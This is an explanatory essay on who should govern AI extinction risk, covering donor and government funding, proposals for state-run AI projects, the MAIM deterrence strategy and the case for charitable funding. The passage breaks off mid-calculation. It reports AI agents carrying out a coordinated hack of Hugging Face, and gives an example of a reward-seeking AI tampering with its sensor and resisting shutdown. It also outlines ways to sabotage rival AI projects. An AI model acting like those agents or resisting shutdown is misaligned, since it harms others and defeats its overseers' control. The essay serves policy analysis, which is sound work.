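# Who should govern AI extinction risk: military and state security institutions or charities

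## Who pays for and runs the response to AI extinction risk today

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Some AI researchers, company heads and officials think the chance is high enough to act on now. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Private donors paid for much of the early work on the risk and still pay for a large share of it, even though a danger of that size sounds like work for a state, especially its defense institutions. People disagree about whether donors should keep paying for so much of the work, and whether it should be led by military and intelligence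 agencies, charities, or civilian public bodies such as regulators and courts.

### The danger

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of mental work, including writing software, planning a campaign and persuading people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard worry about it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could go very quickly from roughly matching people to being much cleverer than them, which would leave its makers little time to learn from mistakes.

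Strictly speaking, extinction risk covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. Bostrom argues that an AI could cause such an outcome without malice. In his best-known example, a factory AI given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI may understand what its makers would have wanted, but it pursues the goal they gave it, and doing so uses up what humans need to live. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early investigation by the largest donor in the field, called the argument "highly speculative" but plausible enough to prepare for. Most funders and agencies work on a broader category, usually called catastrophic risk, which also includes AI-assisted pandemics and large cyberattacks. Their budgets seldom separate the two, so a spending figure for extinction risk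 alone is hard to find.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot restore it. In Bostrom's argument it comes before extinction, but either could happen without the other. People might lose control of AI and survive, or a terrorist with an obedient AI might cause extinction by starting a pandemic. In the same early investigation, Coefficient Giving wrote that before people could lose control of a system, it would probably need to be able to reason about many different domains and act as an agent, choosing actions by their likely consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack ended, so it falls short of loss of control as defined here, but the agents did pursue a plan over several days.

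### How effective altruists came to fund the work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, but worry about AI extinction is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Its staff came to think that such an AI might do enormous harm, and from 2005 the institute worked on preventing that harm. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was the other early centre. When Coefficient Giving first looked into the subject, each institute had a budget of about $1 million a year.

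Larger sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers. The following year Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to EA, began making grants on AI risk. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It chose AI risk because the stakes looked high and few other philanthropists seemed interested. EA funders call a problem neglected when others spend little on it, and they treat that as a reason to give. By 2023 the foundation had made $330 million in grants on AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff, who think it "difficult to overstate" how much the money mattered. The grants funded fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, so many of the people who now work on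 AI safety entered a field that one foundation had largely built.

### Paying, doing and deciding

People who debate who should govern AI extinction risk tend to conflate three questions: who pays for the work, who does it, and who has the authority to decide what AI developers may do and to compel them to comply.

AI Forge is an American government programme that funds university research into AI interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), AI control (keeping a model's behaviour within bounds) and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, developed it with the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command among the sponsors. The government hired a nonprofit,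 Riverside Research, to post the calls for proposals, collect the submissions and negotiate the contracts, but a Governing Council, rather than Riverside, chooses which proposals to fund.

Donors also pay for work that states and companies go on to use. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes the foundation's support for Cybench, a test of how well AI models can hack, created by Percy Liang at Stanford University. National safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, adopted tests of this kind for checking models before release. The foundation also backed Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safeguards meant to hold even when a model is trying to get around them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now do the same kind of work. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two key groups, as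 Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Donors and research groups cannot force an AI developer to take their advice. A foundation can attach conditions to a grant, but the recipient can turn the grant down. A state can forbid a company to sell a model even if the state has spent nothing on safety research, and governments had begun to test this power by 2026. Within the state, the authority might lie with security institutions (the armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the national security staff who direct them) or with civilian ones (regulators, legislatures, courts and civilian safety institutes).

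How officials describe the danger can affect which institutions handle it. In *Security*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) used "securitisation" to mean moving an issue out of ordinary politics by treating it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. On their account, the move succeeds only when an audience accepts it, whether or not the danger is real.

### What donors give

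Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, it reported that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The totals cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people). The foundation counts each grant in the year it promises the money, so spending by the recipients will lag well behind these totals. For example, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research will pay for two years of work, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will pay for three. The largest single AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

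Manifund, a small online grants platform, publishes the best overview of the other donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information and that some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The 2025 figure adds up two public grant lists, one of them for global catastrophic risks |
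| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; by November the foundation had published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | The 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A plan from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly AI, with some other causes |
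| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Hands out money from other donors, some of whom also give through funds in this table |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | The fund publishes no yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Mainly academic research |
| Four smaller funds | 7 | 33 | Coefficient Giving supplies part of the money of one of them, BlueDot Impact |

The rows come to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2025 sum is more reliable because most of it rests on grants already made, but some of its figures are uncertain. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving is well above the foundation's own $351 million, and the two count different things. The $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose original backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is slightly too high, because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the EA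 Forum, put AI's share at 86 percent. The 2026 sum depends on targets, intentions and a $250 million guess about one foundation. People outside these organisations probably can't estimate it more precisely than between $1 billion and $2 billion.

Even the low end would be about 75 percent more than the year before. Donations may grow further, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Still, AI safety is a small cause in philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate work in 2023, around twenty times what they gave for AI safety and security in 2024.

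### What governments spend

Britain has the better funded of the two main safety institutes. DSIT (2025), the country's science and technology department, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026. This is about $161 million, as converted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and twice the institute's planned yearly budget. How much it adds each year depends on how many years the Treasury spreads it over.

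The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to congressional appropriators for more money, presents the $10 million as a plain allocation rather than a maximum. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives a slightly different baseline of $11 million and includes a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. NIST's stated purposes for the increase include faster AI innovation and American market dominance, so not all of the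 extra money would go to safety even if Congress granted it.

By these figures, Coefficient Giving committed about thirty-five times as much in one month of 2026 as CAISI could receive in the year. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, since the donors' commitments cover several years and CAISI's figure is an annual budget. It also leaves out access to models. The British institute tests the most powerful models before companies release them, and a private group with a larger budget would still have to ask for that access.

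Defence money for AI reliability is harder to total. DARPA's AI Forge programme capped each project in its first round at $1.5 million, including overheads, for twelve months of work, and Manifund reports awards of about the same size in the second round. Twenty such awards would cost $30 million. The programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) traces the programme to the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies. Its subjects are close to those that donors have funded for years, but it aims to close what DARPA's *AI Forge* page calls the "mission-ready AI gap" by developing AI that soldiers and analysts can rely on in high-stakes settings. A method for keeping a military AI predictable might also help to keep a superintelligent one under control. But the Governing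 Council is choosing projects for national security use, so the money can fairly be counted only in part as extinction-risk spending.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put US military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, or $2.7 billion a day. Everything in Manifund's table for 2026 would cover about sixteen hours of that. Most of a defence budget goes on salaries, equipment and operations, so most of it is not available for work on AI. But a defence ministry could match all private giving with a very small share of its budget.

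### Companies and shared funds

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and the computing power those staff use. This is a serious omission, because the companies have the most advanced models and can pay far higher salaries than a university. Their contributions to outsiders are easier to see, and Manifund lists several. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, though that figure is not directly comparable to a cash grant. The data company Mercor is giving $5 million. An industry fund that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, set up in 2023 with a little over $10 million appears to be winding down.

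The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify. It is a nonprofit that makes grants, but its wealth depends on its large stake in OpenAI, whose products are among the things that worry safety researchers. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which covers model safety, biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people.

Some of the newest funding combines public and private sources. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, has £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents offered up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and others.

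The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closest to the subject of extinction risk. It pools over £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Its named backers include the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing arm, and the charitable donors Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. According to Manifund, no one has published how much each put in, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government institute, the AI developers or the charities are paying for most of the research.

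## The case for putting military and security agencies in charge

A donor can pay for research on superintelligence but cannot order a company to stop training a model, and can do little to protect that model from a foreign spy agency. People who think security institutions should lead start from that limit. Few of them set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it goes roughly like this:

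1. A state's first duty is to protect its citizens from mass death.
2. Superintelligence threatens mass death, either because a hostile government or terrorist group uses it or because nobody can control it.
3. To prevent this, someone will have to compel companies, keep secrets from foreign spies, spy on rival projects and perhaps use force. Only a state can do all of that.
4. Within the state, the armed forces and intelligence agencies know most about secrecy, spying and force, so they should lead.

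Hardly anyone denies that states have the duty in step 1. People who expect superintelligence to be distant or harmless reject step 2. Defenders of charitable funding mostly attack step 3, because much of the work is research that requires no power over anyone, and a foundation can pay for it years before a government takes the danger seriously. Supporters of civilian authority agree that the state must act but reject step 4, because regulators and courts can also compel companies. Other critics object to step 4 because they think military control would speed up an arms race and make mass death more likely.

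### A government project by 2028

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have "some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, and he thought it absurd to suppose that the government would let a San Francisco startup build it alone.

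Aschenbrenner thought officials would neglect AI until something frightened them, such as a model that helped a novice make a bioweapon. He based this prediction partly on Covid. In late February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The American response to the atomic bomb was similar but slower. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale American effort began in December 1941, nine months after the British government had concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

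He thought the threat of espionage alone would justify a government project. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. To stop China's intelligence services from doing this, he argued, a developer would have to vet its researchers, monitor them constantly and move them into secure government facilities, and the state would have to guard the data centres. He doubted that any private company could manage this without the intelligence agencies.

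He also worried that a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The armed forces could in principle do that already, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety bears most directly on extinction. He argued that competing companies would be tempted to rush through the most dangerous period, while a merged national project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for this. He imagined a project getting ambiguous results from its alignment tests just as it receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone would have to decide within days whether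 to delay the next training run by three months, and he compared such decisions to fighting a war.

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he called descriptive, is that the state will step in, whether or not it should. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent. He argued for one anyway by comparing it with startups, and discussed the civilian alternative only in a short passage on regulation. So he offers a good deal of support for the claim that the state will step in, but much less for the claim that it should.

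### What spies and saboteurs could do

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal within months. In late 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, asked what it would take to keep such a project secure. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies.

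The Harrises write that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources or hackers inside every leading American AI company. American intelligence agencies are not free to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies face no such restriction. The Chinese government may therefore know more about OpenAI's newest work than the American government does, and an advance made in California may help the Chinese military first. The Harrises conclude that the United States has no real lead over China until it secures its labs.

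They also looked at sabotage, touring a large AI data centre in November 2024 with a team of former special forces and intelligence staff. The facility had cost about $2 billion. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When the visitors asked the centre's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." Simple additions to the building could block the cheapest versions of the attack, but nobody had made them.

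Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Most substations that power data centres contain Chinese-made parts that a saboteur could use to gain access. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep running when the server is off. An attacker who controlled one would have privileged access to the server. The Harrises expect Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED if it has not already.

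Outsiders cannot check much of this. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and details of the attacks were blanked out to avoid helping attackers. The public cases cited, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, show that China is trying hard and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has got into every lab. The data-centre findings are easier to accept, because experienced people inspected a real building and its own security chief agreed about the damage.

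Harris and Harris recommend that the United States actively delay China's progress and secure its own labs before pushing on towards superintelligence. A successful delay would also let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if nobody can work out how to control it. They expect investors to keep paying for more capable models. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

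The Harrises are more cautious about who should run the project. After talking to officials in dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that if one department oversaw it, that would probably have to be the Department of Energy, with support from the intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. The department has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The Harrises therefore stop short of proposing military control. The state would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control and the chain of command, while companies would do much of the building.

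### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that superintelligence is a matter of national security but reject a Manhattan Project to build it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They point out that satellites would spot a giant government compound in the desert, and that China would not passively let its rival build a machine that could dominate it or kill everyone. They expect such a project to end in extreme escalation, with human extinction as the worst foreseeable outcome.

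Hendrycks and his co-authors most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. A government might start it anyway for fear of a rival. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent.

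Their strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license and track advanced chips as they track uranium, help developers protect model weights, and press companies to build safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means making a country strong in an AI economy, for example by manufacturing chips and drones at home and writing laws for AI agents. The deterrence plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to stop the great powers from racing to superintelligence. Its name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

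Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance can respond with increasing force:

1. Its intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building by breaking into developers' phones, workplace messages and offices.
2. It sabotages the project in secret. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints and nobody is sure why.
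3. It attacks openly with cyberweapons, for instance by disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. It bombs the data centre or its power supply, though the authors think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. It threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

If the threat works, governments won't have to carry out most of it, because each will hold back knowing that its rivals would wreck a bid for superintelligence before it succeeded. The paper argues that attackers have a large advantage, because developers cannot hide huge data centres or defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

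Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff will stay peaceful only if states manage it carefully. They want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest agreements not to fortify AI projects, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Inspectors, including AI systems that report only whether a site complies, could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. They intend these measures to keep the standoff peaceful until states can verify one another's restraint.

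### Can the threat work?

Most critics of MAIM accept that states must deal with superintelligence, but they doubt the part of step 3 about force because they do not think threats of sabotage would keep anyone safe. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered several of these critics.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state cannot reliably tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the chips inside are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to a mistaken attack or a surprise, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that inspections would reduce the danger. The reply is fair, but it makes MAIM depend on inspections that the great powers have not agreed to. Without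 them, a government would have to guess at its rival's progress from the intelligence it could gather.

Others object that the threat has no clear trigger. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that under MAD everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, whereas no single event marks a bid for superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and argues that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is itself a usable red line and that most projections have it lasting months or years. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying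 how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

The power grid is a convenient example because everyone would notice if it failed. AI research passes from people to machines gradually, with no clear signal when the last human stops contributing. A June 2026 Anthropic essay about models coming closer to improving themselves without human help suggests that this red line is no longer distant. A government that waited for full automation might act too late, but acting earlier would mean attacking ordinary commercial research.

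Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the problem of escalation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military. They warn that a government with poor intelligence might strike too early, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for total dominance to be the coercive act and sabotage a form of self-defence. They say gradual steps and prior warning would help both sides avoid a misunderstanding. That may be enough if the sabotage only spoils a training run, but it is harder to believe it would be enough for a missile strike on American or Chinese soil.

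Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state whose superintelligence project is sabotaged loses little more than if it had given the project up, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if a state were not deterred. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They still believe that in practice no state would press on against such resistance. But if protection costs and greater caution are all that MAIM can impose on a determined rival, it would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

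*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why the nuclear comparison may mislead. Suppose a state is thinking about a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Attacking makes sense only if the prize for winning is larger than

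V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is zero, a state with an even chance of success, π, needs a prize worth more than 100. If π falls to one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 900. Submarines and other weapons that can survive a first strike keep π low, so both sides do better to wait. A more destructive war would give them more reason to wait.

Waiting is not safe in a race to AGI. Under the model's assumptions, a leader that succeeds dominates the follower completely, and the follower has no second strike to threaten it with. If the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers the full disaster as well. Holding back therefore does not protect a state from catastrophe, and a larger catastrophe does not discourage racing in the way that a larger nuclear war discourages attack. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered the objection that MAIM lacks a second strike by saying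 that it relies on preemption, not retaliation. A state disrupts the rival's project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore depends on the sabotage working in time.

Some security researchers would rather make attacks less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could ride out a conflict without losing its technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. Harris and Harris also disagree with MAIM on policy. They want the United States to protect its data centres and keep a lead over China, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors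 think heavy protection would alarm China and want both countries to stay vulnerable. A president who put the security agencies in charge would still have to choose between these policies.

### If AI is like a nuclear weapon

In early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over the limits the company had set on military use of its model Claude. In response, several writers argued that a company that says it is building something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon cannot expect to keep it under private control.

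Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made the case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson asked readers to take the comparison literally. If a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he argued, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He concluded that Anthropic could either let Congress and the president decide how the state uses its models, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. He presented this as an argument about power more than morality, because he thought people with guns would not tolerate an independent rival. He granted that current models do not yet rival the military.

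Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gave the argument a stronger basis in political theory in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that a state must hold a monopoly on force, because a government that a private army can defeat cannot enforce laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If frontier AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, a company that fully controls it is like a citizen with a nuclear bomb. Smith is a friend of Amodei and dislikes how the Trump administration behaved, but he concluded that Anthropic should submit to the state.

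*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) presents the same idea as a story set in 1945. A private firm that sells fast food and weapons has built the atomic bomb. It offers President Truman a bomb with a switch that disarms it near cities, but only the firm can turn the switch off. Erik Torenberg thinks anyone who sides with the firm must explain why it deserves more power over the bomb than the elected government. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies, so he has a commercial interest in how the military buys technology.

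Thompson quotes a more democratic version of the argument from Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Luckey said that voters can remove the politicians who direct the army but not a chief executive. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the military, and sees the same logic as a threat. According to Fortune (2026), he had spent six months telling technology executives that the government was going to nationalise them.

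Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, agreed that a private firm probably should not set policy for the military, but he objected to the government's methods. The government had signed a contract containing Anthropic's limits, and he thought the rational response would have been to cancel it. By threatening to ruin the company instead, he argued, officials told every investor that the state will disregard private property when it wants something.

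The weapon comparison is a good argument against giving a private company the last word on superintelligence, but it offers little reason to prefer one part of the state over another. Thompson wants Congress and the president to decide, and in 1946, after a long fight, Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission. The comparison also depends on somebody being able to control the AI. Smith states this condition when he imagines Amodei as emperor of the Earth, which he expects only if superintelligence "does not become fully autonomous". If it does become fully autonomous, the Pentagon would lose control of it just as a company would.

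### From advice to ownership

Governments have many options between leaving AI to private companies and starting a new Manhattan Project, though people often discuss state control as if those were the only two.

| Form of control | What the state does | Who decides whether to build and release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Security advice and testing | Warns companies about spies, tests models for dangerous abilities | The company |
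| Reporting rules | Requires companies to disclose large training runs and test results | The company, with the state watching |
| Contracts | Buys models or research and negotiates terms of use | The company, though it may come to depend on the contract |
| Export controls and limits on access | Restricts who may buy chips or use a model | The company, unless the state blocks it |
| Joint project with the labs | Brings companies together at secure sites under state supervision | Mostly the state |
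| Nationalised project | Owns the models and employs the researchers | The state |

Aschenbrenner, like Harris and Harris, has something like the joint project in mind. He did not rule out full nationalisation, but he expected a relationship more like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with AI and cloud companies agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge their efforts. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely more on export controls and information security at home, and would use force only against foreign projects.

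The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis, describes how a government could increase its control over AI labs in stages. The government first asks for information about models, then attaches conditions to their release, then draws the labs into classified work and military supply. It takes a company over only if these measures fail or a crisis arrives. The analysis places the United States early in this sequence because a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to new models before release but rejected licensing. On this view, formal nationalisation is not close, and it is more likely that labs will stay privately owned while the government treats them like defence contractors.

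Four kinds of event could push Washington further. A model might pass a widely recognised danger threshold, for example by making biological weapons much easier to build. Officials might learn too late about a major training run. The armed forces might come to depend on a model so heavily that they demand guaranteed access to it. Or China might make a breakthrough. Only some of these have much to do with extinction. A government that takes over a lab to guarantee military access or keep up with China may have no plan for making the lab's AI safer.

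China has more power over its companies than the United States does, so it has less need to seize them. Chinese officials influence the labs through registration rules, computing power, contracts and party channels, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". A takeover could drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. American officials would face the same problem, which supports the doubts Harris and Harris heard about government managers.

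The argument from state duty is strongest near the top of the table. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that no company or charity can find out, so they are the natural advisers to the labs on security. The argument is weaker further down, where it also depends on Aschenbrenner's claim that events will move too fast for ordinary regulators. Even outright nationalisation does not have to be military. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for it on public-interest grounds. They say both companies began by promising to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but market incentives turned them into corporations that protect their investors. If the government took over a lab for those reasons, it could put the lab under a civilian department as easily as under the Pentagon.

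## The case for charitable funding

Most defenders of charitable funding think someone had to start work on the danger from AI before governments did. Few think charities should govern AI, and most look to the state for binding rules. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), set out the views of Coefficient Giving, which Alexander Berger runs. They write that governments have "a crucial role to play", and the work they value includes proposals, such as California's SB 53, to make large AI developers adopt safety practices.

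Donors and supporters of state control therefore disagree less than they seem to. A donor can accept that only a state can compel a company and still think it was right to fund research in 2016, when no state was close to doing so.

### Why neglect attracts donors

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Coefficient Giving, explained why the foundation had chosen AI. The foundation compares causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more work would help).

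Karnofsky considered the cause important partly because he saw at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he thought the stakes were so much higher than in the foundation's other policy causes that even a small chance of one justified the work.

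He found the danger neglected, with only a few organisations working on it. Most of them were connected to effective altruism and had few links to mainstream AI research. Elon Musk, the one large private donor, had turned most of his attention to OpenAI. Some government funders were interested but seemed to be "under heavy constraints".

He worried most about tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on something so distant could be futile. He changed his mind partly because researchers showed him problems they could already study. For example, an AI that learns by collecting rewards might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that measures them, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. It might need a lot of real-world data to learn this, so it could look safe in testing and misbehave later.

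EA funders care about neglect because they try to count only what would not have happened without them. In an example from Campos and Schiff, a grant to a researcher called Alice may add a great deal if nobody else is working on her problem, but little if ten other teams are, since they might find her results anyway. By this reasoning, low government spending on a danger makes a private gift more valuable. The same reasoning counted against funding work on climate change, which the foundation considered serious but less neglected than AI, as its spokesman explained in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* (2019).

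The argument gets weaker as governments spend more, and it is not a reason for them to hold back. Governments were slow to act, but in its early years the foundation, the largest donor, did want them to hold back from regulation. Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks, and rules might drive research underground or abroad.

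Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy grants, explained one reason for this caution in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), published under the foundation's old name. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose a second grant has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

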